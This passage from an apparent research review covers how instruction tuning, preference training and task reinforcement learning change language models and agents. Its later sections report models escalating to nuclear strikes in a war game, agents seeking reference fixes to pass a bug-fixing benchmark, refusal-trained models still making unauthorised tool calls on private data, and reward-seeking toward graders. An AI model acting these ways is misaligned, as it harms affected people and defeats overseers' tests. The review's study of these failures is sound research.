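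Training closed between 75% and 100% of the gap. Learning to wait accounted for only part of the improvement. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first stage alone raised accuracy from 44.7% to 55.6%. Adding the second stage raised it to 60.0% with prewritten earlier replies and to 71.7% with the model's own replies. A model apparently has to practise answering after the kind of replies it actually gives. Training also lowered the smallest model's score by 7.6 points when it got all the pieces at once.

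These results contradict Liu and colleagues' claim that better training alone can't close the gap, at least for this benchmark. The benchmark's simulated user is cooperative and eventually supplies every detail. In a small test where the user gave false values and later corrected them, the trained Llama-3.1-8B did about as well as with a cooperative user. Liu and colleagues' argument is stronger for users who never state an important requirement.

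None of these studies compared a base model with its tuned version, so they can't establish that alignment training causes models to get lost. It is plausible that it does, and in MINT, Llama 2 70B gained less from extra turns after RLHF. But untuned models prompted with URIAL fell further behind their tuned versions on the second turn of a conversation, which suggests that tuning can help with later turns. Preference training, single-turn instruction data, or a base model's tendency to continue a question with an answer could each cause models to answer early.

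### Confidence after tuning

A model could ask for help or decline to answer when it is unsure, provided that its uncertainty is visible. One place to look is the probability it assigns to its own answer. In September 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared these probabilities in five base models and their tuned versions, using 22,267 factual questions. For an answer y of T tokens to a question x, they measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

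p̄ = exp( (1/T) · Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

A two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.92 has a confidence of about 0.954. Huang and colleagues counted wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their counts, give the share of answers at or above that threshold that were wrong.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Share wrong, base | Share wrong, tuned |
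|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common in the tuned models as in the base models, partly because the tuned models gave two to four times as many confident answers overall. The tuned models were also wrong 10% to 26% of the time when they were at least 95% confident, compared with about 3% or 4% for the base models.

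Asking a tuned model the same question again doesn't reliably expose these errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error, the model kept giving the same wrong answer in 68.4% of cases. Consistency across attempts is useful in an agent that fixes bugs, but here it would make a false answer look more trustworthy.

The prompts also differed. The base models got a short instruction and two solved examples, while the tuned models got the question in their chat template. To test the effect of this difference, Huang and colleagues gave the tuned versions of three models a bare question with no template.

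| Model | Confident errors, base with examples | Tuned, chat template | Tuned, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Removing the chat template eliminated 49% of the increase in overconfidence for Mistral, 66% for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The template therefore seems to account for most of the increase in Qwen and Llama, although the paper attributes most of the overconfidence to changes in the models' weights. The increase that remained can't be attributed to training alone, because the bare question also lacked the base prompt's instruction and examples.

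The study's counts for the same model also differ between tables. For example, the tuned Qwen3-8B has 1,768 confident errors in one table and 924 in another. Tuning lowers accuracy in one table but raises it in another. Confidence changes in the same direction throughout, but the size of the change is uncertain.

Following one model through its training stages gives a better idea of what preference training contributes. Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and the three Tülu 3 checkpoints built on it. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after instruction tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so length doesn't explain the increase. DPO added the most errors, but the stages before and after it also added some.

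They also gave an already tuned Mistral-7B up to ten rounds of DPO on the same data. It made 1,615 confident errors before this extra training and only slightly more, 1,630, after one round, which is a more typical amount. After eight rounds it made 2,409, and its accuracy had fallen to 43.8%, from 47.6% after the first round. The model was already a chat model at the start, so a switch from a base prompt to a chat prompt can't explain the rise in errors.

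The DPO loss helps explain why repetition is harmful, because it always rewards a larger gap between the preferred and rejected answers, even when the model already strongly favors the preferred one. Huang and colleagues capped the gap, with a lower cap when the original model was uncertain. After eight rounds, the capped version made 1,559 confident errors, 35% fewer than ordinary DPO, and kept its accuracy at 47.6%.

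### Predicting text and writing answers

Tuned models also get worse at predicting the next token, the task they were first trained for. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) used nine collections of text to compare the base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with versions trained by RLHF. The tuned models made worse predictions even on instruction data and chat conversations, which resemble what they had trained on. The tuned models had also been through instruction tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

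Prompt format could explain part of this, but probably not all of it. A tuned model normally receives text in its chat template, so ordinary text without one is unfamiliar. To check whether the loss was superficial, Li and colleagues trained both versions further on text from each collection. This should have reduced any disadvantage from an unfamiliar format, but the tuned models still predicted the text worse.

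Li and colleagues also tested how highly each model ranked the correct next token in passages from stories, ignoring the probabilities themselves. Llama 2's chat version again did worse than its base version, so badly scaled probabilities don't fully explain the loss.

The tuned models predicted their own writing well. A tuned model gave its top choice for the next token an average probability of nearly 0.9 on text it had generated, while the base models stayed well below 0.7. On text written by people, the tuned models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did.

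This predictability shows up in whole answers. Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, such as a request to explain the differences between Python and JavaScript. On average, the most common 10-gram (a run of ten words or tokens) appeared in 60% of a tuned model's answers to the same prompt. Long phrases recurred in the same order, with more varied text between them. The base model's answers lacked this pattern, even after the researchers adjusted the sampling so that both models' phrasing was similarly varied overall.

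Li and colleagues interpret the repeated phrases as a kind of plan. A model writing a long answer has to build on its own earlier words, so it helps to aim for passages it can reliably continue. They also found that a simple classifier could predict upcoming tokens, up to three beyond the next one, more accurately from a tuned model's internal state than from a base model's. This is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem, because repetitive text is easier to predict whether or not the model planned it.

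They argue that some trade-off is unavoidable for a model of fixed size. A model has to keep many continuations open, including bad ones, to predict arbitrary documents, but it has to settle on one and stick to it to write a good answer. When instructions arrive gradually over a conversation, settling early is also why a model defends an answer of 80% when the correct answer is 60%.

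## How reinforcement learning on whole tasks changes agents

An agent that makes a mistake can still finish its task if it notices in time. Instruction tuning and preference training give a model little practice at noticing its mistakes, because they mostly use good example answers and judgements of single replies. In task reinforcement learning, the model works through the whole task, deals with the mistakes it makes along the way, and gets a reward at the end.

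### One training step

A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for math problems. The model attempts the same task G times, and a program gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

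Training raises the probability of everything the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for attempts with a negative one. It ignores text from the environment, such as test results. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a KL penalty usually keeps the model close to its starting point, as in RLHF. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO doesn't need one because it compares each attempt with the others.

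Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the Django username bug, which affects two patterns. In all eight, it starts by fixing only the ASCII pattern. In two, it then tests a Unicode name, sees the failure and fixes the second pattern. In the other six, it submits too early and fails. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The incomplete first edit appears in every attempt, so its increases and decreases roughly cancel:

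2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58 ≈ 0

The extra test and the second edit appear only in the successful attempts, so training makes them more likely without anyone having to label them as good steps.

This also shows why the first step may not improve. An attempt that fixed both patterns at once would earn a reward of 1, the same as an attempt that recovered from a mistake. As the model gets better at recovering, a poor first step lowers its average reward less, so training does less to discourage one.

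If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that task. This is common. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that only about 20% of prompts gave a useful signal when they trained models to call software tools (*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*). Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to groups with nearly all successes or nearly all failures. A success has an advantage of 3.9 if it is the only one in 16 attempts, but only 1 if eight of the 16 succeed.

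The check at the end also has to be sound, because a model can learn to pass it without doing the task.

### More attempts or more turns

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* introduced Pass@(K,T), the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds when each can last at most T turns. The estimate uses the same formula as Pass@k, counting only successes within the turn limit.

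A higher K gives the agent more fresh starts, and a higher T gives it more time in each attempt to use what it finds. The two aren't interchangeable. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may first have to search for the film to learn the director's name. More attempts with one search each won't help unless the agent already knows or guesses that name.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used this measure to compare models before and after task reinforcement learning. The starting models they call "base" were mainly Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained. Qwen's developers add "-Base" to the names of checkpoints that have only been pretrained. The study therefore shows what task reinforcement learning adds to a model that can already follow instructions.

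The table gives the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in eight attempts, before and after GRPO. FrozenLake is a game in which the agent must cross a grid to reach a goal. In the programming tasks, the agent submits a program, sees the test results and can revise it. BFCL is a benchmark that tests how well models call software tools.

| Task (full turn limit) | Quarter of the turns, before | Quarter of the turns, after | All turns, before | All turns, after |
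|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| Programming (10) | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| BFCL tool use (24) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| Database queries (10) | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

Training improved scores on all four tasks when the agent could use all its turns. When it had only a quarter of them, training lowered three of the scores and left the one for database queries unchanged. The reversal was larger for Qwen3-8B in programming, where training lowered the score from 42.8% to 31.5% at the tightest turn limit.

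Some tasks are impossible in so few turns, but this doesn't explain the result. A model could in principle solve any of the programming or database tasks in one turn. In the other two settings, both versions scored well below the maximum that the limit allowed.

### Recovery without better steps

Zhu and colleagues then compared the two versions of Qwen3-4B on single steps. They took situations from the middle of runs, half from each version, and had both versions choose the next action 16 times in each. In the grid game, they calculated exactly how good each move was, assuming perfect play afterwards. In programming, they scored each action by the share of tests the next program passed.

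They also created situations in which an error had just been made. In the grid game, they made a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In programming, they had a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, alter the code so that it passed fewer tests.

| Measure | Programming | Grid game |
|---|---|---|
| Trained version chose the better next step, ordinary situations | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Trained version chose the better next step, after an injected error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
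| Finished the task after an injected error, before training | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Finished the task after an injected error, after training | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The trained version's next step was better less than half the time in ordinary situations, but about two-thirds of the time after an error. It also did slightly worse early in a run and better later, when there had been more chances for something to go wrong.

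The change in next-step quality is the best evidence here that training improved recovery from errors specifically. The completion rates are weaker evidence for this, because the trained version also finishes more tasks without an injected error. Injected errors may also differ from an agent's own errors. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues used 191 tool-use runs in which one of the two versions had made an invalid call. The trained version corrected the error in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the original.

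The programming measure may undervalue some steps, since a program that fails more tests can still reveal something useful about the problem. But next steps also did not improve in the grid game, where the researchers could calculate the value of every move.

During GRPO training on programming, the average reward for whole tasks gradually rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097, measured on a fixed set of 512 situations. Zhu and colleagues warn that this is a risk when actions can't be undone. An agent may be good at recovering from a bad edit, but that skill doesn't help after it has sent money to the wrong account.

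### Small changes that add up over a run

An agent's behavior over a whole run can change a great deal without its individual steps becoming unusual. Zhu and colleagues tested this on command-line tasks by measuring how likely the original model was to take each action. The average negative log-likelihood, −ln p(action | history), which is higher for less likely actions, was 12.20 for the trained version's actions and 10.25 for the original's own. That gap corresponds to a factor of about seven in probability, and the two distributions overlapped substantially.

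They then added up the differences between the two versions over a run:

LLR = Σ [ln π_RL(rₜ | hₜ) − ln π₀(rₜ | hₜ)]

Here hₜ is the history at turn t, rₜ is everything the model wrote in that turn, π_RL is the trained model and π₀ is the original. A positive total means the trained model was more likely than the original to produce the run. The total was about 228 for the trained model's successful runs and 26 for the original's. Longer runs don't explain the gap, which was still 185.9 between runs of similar length.

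Zhu and colleagues suggest that training makes a model better at combining steps that were already plausible. Each step in a run can be plausible while the whole run is so unlikely that the original model would almost never produce it, even in many attempts.

The analysis is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Models generally give their own text a higher probability than other models do, so almost any training would produce a positive total for the trained model's own runs. The total also includes the model's written reasoning, which the per-action figures exclude. And an agent can usually solve a task in many ways, so a low probability for one exact run doesn't make success unlikely.

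### Varying the turn limit during training

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, BudgetMix, trains the model with different turn limits. For each task, it picks a limit at random from 10%, 20%, and so on up to 100% of the full allowance. All 16 attempts in a group share that limit, the prompt includes the number of turns left, and an attempt that runs out of turns earns no reward. Under a tight limit, an agent that makes a mistake may have no time to recover, so good early steps earn more reward than poor ones.

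After BudgetMix training, Qwen3-4B solved 38.1% of the programming tasks at least once in eight attempts when limited to a quarter of the turns, compared with 34.0% before reinforcement learning and 29.2% after ordinary GRPO. Across both models, all four kinds of task and three training algorithms, BudgetMix beat ordinary training by an average of 7.5 points at the tightest turn limit. It did no worse than ordinary training with the full allowance of turns, and single-step quality no longer fell during training.

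Rewarding each step directly also worked in the grid game, where the researchers knew the exact value of every move. Exact values are rarely available in realistic tasks. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score each step instead, the scores didn't consistently help.

### Can training widen what a model can solve?

Earlier work on single-turn problems suggested that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on math, programming and visual problems. The math models started as base models in the strict sense. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B did on competition problems that it didn't see in training.

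| GRPO steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After 450 training steps, the model was almost three times as likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but it solved fewer problems when it had 256 attempts. On AIME 2024, a 30-question math competition, the base model solved 23 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

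Lucky guesses could inflate Pass@256 in math, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 very hard school-math problems at least once, and for 24 of them at least one solution had sound reasoning. Programming results followed the same trend, even though it is nearly impossible to guess a program that passes every test. The gain in Pass@1 may come partly from better formatting, because the base models got no examples and often formatted their answers badly.

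*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes the conclusion, arguing that training rewards correct reasoning as well as correct final answers. Pass@k would miss an improvement in reasoning if it counted right answers reached by bad reasoning as successes.

Yue and colleagues suggested that training over many turns might overcome the limit. Zhu and colleagues' results support this, since their trained agents stayed ahead of the original models as the number of attempts rose to 128. One difference between the studies is that Zhu and colleagues started from models that had already been through post-training. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also started from tuned models in programming and still saw the original models catch up.

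*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* reports a weaker result for agents. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 200 questions and tested on 100 others that needed two linked searches. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 questions and the original model solved 77. With one attempt, the trained model did slightly worse, with a success rate of 33.5% compared with 36.3% for the original.

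The trained model solved five questions that the other model didn't, and failed one that the other model solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. Failing a question 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve it, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 64 more than half the time.

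The contrast with instruction tuning is clearer. A copy of the model tuned on expert solutions to the same 200 training questions solved only 73. The reinforcement learning version solved nine questions that the tuned copy didn't, while the tuned copy solved only one that the reinforcement learning version didn't. The tuned copy's searches were also less varied, with an average of 14.7 different search sequences per question, compared with 40.1 for the original and 45.5 for the reinforcement learning version.

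### When a higher average means greater consistency

An agent can become more or less consistent as its Pass@1, the average success rate on a single attempt, rises. Suppose an agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest. If training teaches it to always solve another 10% of the tasks, its Pass@1 and its chance of solving a task in all of eight attempts both rise to 60%. If training instead gives it a 60% chance on every task, its Pass@1 is the same, but its chance of eight successes falls from 50% to 1.7%.

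If p̄ is the average success rate across tasks and attempts are independent, the average chance of k successes in a row is between p̄ᵏ and p̄. A very high average therefore guarantees reasonable consistency, but consistency can vary widely when the average is middling.

In *AGENTRL*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on five kinds of AgentBench task at once, which raised its average success rate from 37.2% to 70.4%. The trained model completed 94.5% of the chores in the household game, which implies that its chance of completing the same chore four times in a row is at least 80% on average. It completed 51.7% of the Linux command-line tasks, so its average chance of four successes in a row on the same task could be anywhere from 7% to 52%.

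Zhang and colleagues repeated each test four times, and the household score had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. The overall score was therefore stable, but the agent could still have failed different chores each time. MiMo's success rate, which nearly doubled after post-training, is also an average.

Yue and colleagues give more direct evidence on single-turn problems. After training, Qwen2.5-7B was more consistent, with more problems that it solved nearly every time, more that it never solved, and fewer that it solved occasionally.

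GRPO should tend to make a model more consistent on its training tasks, because it learns only from tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail, and it keeps reinforcing the successful attempts until every attempt succeeds. Liu and colleagues found that once every attempt at a prompt had succeeded, all the attempts in the next pass through the data usually succeeded too. For most of the run, the chance of this was above 80% in single-turn training and above 90% in multi-turn training. But the model was training on these prompts, so it could be less consistent on new tasks.

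Zhu and colleagues' main scores measure whether an agent succeeds at least once in eight attempts, so they don't show whether the agents became better at repeating a success.

### When training collapses

Training with a reward only at the end of a task can also ruin a model's tool use. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on 300 multi-turn questions from BFCL. Both had already been through post-training. A model earned a positive reward only if it completed the whole interaction. The table gives average scores on other BFCL questions.

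| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| GRPO alone | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Instruction tuning on BFCL | 16.75 | 20.0 |
| Instruction tuning, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0.0 |
| GRPO alternating with correct solutions | 20.0 | 23.25 |
| GRPO alternating with correct solutions and written reflections | 25.75 | 19.5 |

The failure started when stray special markers, which open a tool call or end a turn, appeared in ordinary replies. In the end, the smaller model often opened a tool call and immediately ended its turn.

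The collapsed Qwen2.5 model kept some of its ability. On ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, it scored 0.0 in the format used for training but 24.75 in a different one, close to the untrained model's 26.0. Hao and colleagues conclude that training had broken the model's use of the format, which hid its skill. The evidence covers only simpler tasks, though, because both versions of the model scored zero on the benchmark's multi-turn part.

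Instruction tuning beforehand prevented the collapse in Qwen2.5 but not in Qwen3. Qwen3 improved a lot before it collapsed, so stopping training earlier would have kept some of the gain. Alternating between supervised training and GRPO worked for both models. Whenever every attempt at a question failed, so that GRPO alone would learn nothing from it, the researchers added a correct solution to the next round of supervised training.

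The remedy made the models more dependent on one format. In ACEBench's unfamiliar format, Qwen2.5's score fell from 26.0 to 8.75 with one alternating method and 12.0 with the other. It fell to zero with instruction tuning alone, a more severe case of the problem Code Llama had with its [PYTHON] tag.

Zhang and colleagues avoided collapse while training Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters for more than 1,000 steps, without any instruction tuning of their own first. Even the smallest model averaged 60.0%. Their method penalised attempts that ended abnormally, which should discourage empty calls like those Hao and colleagues saw. It also let an older copy of the model choose some actions, to keep the attempts varied, and scaled the advantages separately for each kind of task. Without the older copy, a 14-billion-parameter model's average fell from 65.0% to 60.7%, and without the separate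 scaling it fell to 59.4%.

Training on one kind of task could still damage performance on others. A 14-billion-parameter model trained only on database tasks completed 0.2% of the household chores, down from 8.7% before training. A single model trained on all five kinds of task did about as well on average as the best specialist for each.

### Multi-turn data that didn't help

Training examples with several turns don't necessarily improve multi-turn tool use either. Liu and colleagues made two sets of about 700 examples from the same sources, one with single-turn requests and one with longer conversations, and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B on each. They again call the starting model "base", although it had already been post-trained.

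| Training data | BFCL, multi-turn | BFCL, single-turn (synthetic) | BFCL, single-turn (from users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 22.7 | 88.5 | 79.3 |
| Single-turn | 20.2 | 89.5 | 79.9 |
| Multi-turn | 15.9 | 88.6 | 80.7 |

The multi-turn examples lowered the multi-turn score by 6.8 points. Liu and colleagues think the conversations were noisy training data, because a poor decision in an early turn can count as correct and then cause mistakes in later turns. Each result comes from one training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

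This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' results. In Liu and colleagues' reinforcement learning setup, the model writes the next response in a fixed conversation, and a program scores it. The model doesn't have to continue from its own earlier mistakes, so it gets less practice recovering from them than an agent that works through the whole task.

Their tests also show that a small gain could easily come from something other than training. Changing the random seed alone moved multi-turn scores by up to about three points, as much as Zhang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model gained on BFCL, which wasn't among its training tasks. Putting the whole history into one user message, instead of using the model's own chat template, lowered scores by six to eight points. For Qwen3-4B, adding a few instructions to the system prompt helped at least as much as reinforcement learning typically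 does.

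## Harmful and unwanted actions before and after alignment training

A success rate measures how often an agent finishes its tasks, but not what it does along the way. An agent that deletes a colleague's files while fixing a bug still gets full credit if the tests pass, and an agent that refuses to falsify a record fails if its task was to file that record. Training on whole tasks can raise success rates a great deal, so it matters whether the training also changes which actions a model takes.

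### Nuclear strikes in a war game

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison between an untuned model and tuned ones. In its simulations, language models ran eight fictional countries, each with its own history, goals and rivalries. On each of 14 turns, the model running a country read about the state of the world, wrote private reasoning and chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks and disarmament to invasion and nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 then summarised the consequences for the next turn.

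The researchers tested GPT-4-Base, which had no instruction tuning or RLHF, and four models trained with RLHF. Each model played ten simulations in each of three scenarios, running all eight countries in every simulation. The table shows the neutral scenario, which starts without an attack. The middle columns give the share of all actions.

| Model | Non-violent escalation | Violent escalation | Nuclear strikes | Escalation score |
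|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Base | 11.60% | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.02% | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.87 |
| GPT-4 | 4.78% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.78 |
| Claude 2.0 | 1.74% | 0.03% | 0.00% | 4.79 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 2.84% | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.44 |

GPT-4-Base launched about 20 nuclear strikes per simulation, GPT-3.5 about one and GPT-4 none. Yet GPT-4-Base and GPT-3.5 effectively tied on escalation score. GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher, but the margins of error are about three points each. Their scores were also close when the game began with an invasion (21.88 for GPT-3.5 and 20.00 for GPT-4-Base) or a cyberattack (17.79 and 17.61).

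### What the escalation score measures

Each action earns points according to its severity:

points = 2ˣ − 4

Here x runs from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for a nuclear strike. De-escalation scores −2 points, waiting or sending a message 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and a nuclear strike 60. The overall score is the total points for one country's turn, averaged over countries and turns. Fifteen acts of posturing, such as forming an alliance or building up the military, add as many points as one nuclear strike.

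Because the points add up, a country that takes more actions gets a higher score. The published counts and percentages imply that GPT-3.5 took about 580 actions per simulation, twice as many as GPT-4-Base. About half of GPT-3.5's score came from posturing, even after subtracting its points for de-escalation, and nuclear strikes contributed less than one point. For GPT-4-Base, nuclear strikes contributed about 11 of the 19 points. The base model's actions were considerably more severe on average, at roughly 7.4 points per action, compared with 4.1 for GPT-3.5 and 1.4 for GPT-4.

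Much of GPT-4-Base's high nuclear rate could come from not distinguishing well between the options, rather than from a preference for war. Two of the 27 actions are nuclear, so an agent choosing at random would pick one 7.4% of the time, close to the model's 7.08%. Random choices would average 11.9 points per action, more than the base model did. Rivera and colleagues found that its choices were spread much more evenly over the list than those of the tuned models. They weren't entirely random, since four of the 27 actions (14.8%) are violent but not nuclear, and it chose these only 5.65% of the time.

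### Did the base model understand the game?

The reasoning that GPT-4-Base wrote suggests that it was often continuing some other kind of document instead of playing the game as a government. Once it copied the prompt's description of what the reasoning should contain. Another time it wrote the opening text of *Star Wars*, then had its country start peace negotiations. Before one nuclear attack, it wrote that many countries have nuclear weapons and added, "We have it! Let's use it."

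The prompt was a poor fit for a base model. It gave instructions and asked for JSON output, as it did with the tuned models. This format worked worst in Qin and colleagues' tests of base models. GPT-4-Base also had a shorter context window, so the researchers left out the history of past actions and included only summaries of their consequences. They tested several changes to the prompts and concluded that this omission didn't significantly affect the results. Nobody tested the base model by giving it a log of sensible decisions to continue, which would be a fairer test of how it acts when it has a clear role.

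GPT-3.5 did not have this trouble with the prompt. In one simulation, its stated reasoning was that a rival's new nuclear weapons threatened its country's security and influence, and it launched a full nuclear attack to remove the threat. A better prompt might well prevent many of the base model's strikes, but GPT-3.5's attack followed from a coherent argument.

GPT-4 is the closest tuned counterpart of GPT-4-Base. It had about half the base model's escalation score and launched no nuclear strikes. This is the best evidence in the study that tuning reduced escalation, although the prompts differed and GPT-4's training included more than RLHF. GPT-3.5's high score shows that a model can still escalate after RLHF, but it doesn't show how RLHF affected escalation, because the researchers didn't test GPT-3.5's base version. The four tuned models' scores ranged from 4.44 to 20.87.

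### Looking up the answer

Base models behaved quite differently when they fixed software bugs. Qin and colleagues searched the commands in 4,000 ASAP test trajectories from each of six base models for attempts to use the internet, where the models might have found the original fix. Copying that fix would count as a success in the benchmark without showing any skill at repair.

| Base model | Tried to use the network | Appeared to seek the reference solution |
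|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 86 | 9 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 25 | 5 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Total, of 24,000 | 144 (0.60%) | 17 (0.07%) |

Another 41 trajectories contained attempts to read external documentation, which is often a normal part of programming. Even if every apparent search for a solution had produced the fix, these searches would have added at most 0.23 percentage points to any model's success rate. The two models that fixed the fewest bugs with the same scaffold, Qwen3-30B and Gemma4, made most of the attempts.

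The rate at which untuned models take unwanted actions therefore varies between tests. In the war game, the prompt listed nuclear attacks beside trade agreements, and the model only had to choose one. In the bug-fixing tests, the model had to think of going online and write the command itself, while continuing a log that began with a tuned model's investigation of local files. That opening may have partly restrained the untuned model, as alignment training does a tuned agent.

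The audit has no tuned models for comparison and covers only one kind of shortcut. The low rate also isn't evidence that the models understood the shortcut to be wrong, since they may simply have assigned it a low probability as the next command.

### From refusing in chat to refusing in action

Alignment training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, mostly in conversation. An agent can do harm without writing a harmful sentence, for example by changing a student's grade or retrieving a patient's private records. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat also refuse to take actions like these.

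Researchers wrote matched versions of requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. The first version was an ordinary chat message, the second gave the model five software tools for the job, such as one for placing trades or changing grades, and the third added more pressure to use the tools. A program checked each tool call against 20 rules, covering actions such as requesting protected data or acting without authorisation. Each of five instruction-tuned models received 384 harmful requests.

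The main measure is how often a model made a forbidden call when it had the tools, counting only requests it had refused in chat. The last column below, calculated from the published rates, gives the same figure for requests the model had not refused in chat. Both use the ordinary tool version, without the added pressure.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
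|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 14% |

Qwen and Llama each refused about three-quarters of the harmful requests in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely as Llama to act on a request it had refused. A developer who looked only at the chat results would expect the two models to be about equally safe.

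The refusals partly carried over. Every model made fewer unsafe calls on requests it had refused in chat than on those it hadn't. The difference was large for Llama and small for Qwen. Some of this difference may come from the requests themselves, since a model is more likely to refuse a blatantly harmful request in either setting.

Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so some of its apparent safety came from using tools less often overall.

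The comparison changes the wording of the prompts as well as the availability of tools. The chat messages never mentioned tools, while the other versions told the model to use particular ones, so the wording could account for some of the gap. The rules flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of harmless runs as unsafe, which is too few to explain the main result.

Explicit safety reminders helped some models much more than others. With a neutral system prompt, Gemma acted on 25% of the requests it had refused in chat, and with reminders it acted on 3%. Llama's rate fell from 37% to 11%, and Qwen's from 63% to 39%. Mistral's barely changed, from 25% to 23%.

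Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They found a direction associated with refusal by subtracting a model's average internal state on harmless chat requests from its average on harmful ones. In four of the five models, activity along this direction was weaker when tools were available. Weaker activity predicted unsafe tool calls in all five.

Restoring the refusal signal to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe tool calls, depending on the model, and less than half in most models. When an unsafe call was prevented, the model usually made no call rather than a safer one. The weaker signal therefore partly explains the unsafe calls, but strengthening it enough to nearly eliminate them also suppressed harmless tool use or damaged the output.

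Leading models have this problem too, not just small open ones. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models, and all of them sometimes made the forbidden tool call and then refused in words.

The two studies show that alignment training's effect on what a model says poorly predicts its effect on what the model does. Neither study included base models, so they don't show how many unsafe calls the training prevents.

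### Siding with the grader

Task reinforcement learning trains actions directly, but the reward depends only on the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that does what they intended gets the same reward as one that has learned to work out what the grader will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to distinguish these two kinds of model by changing what a model believed about its grader.

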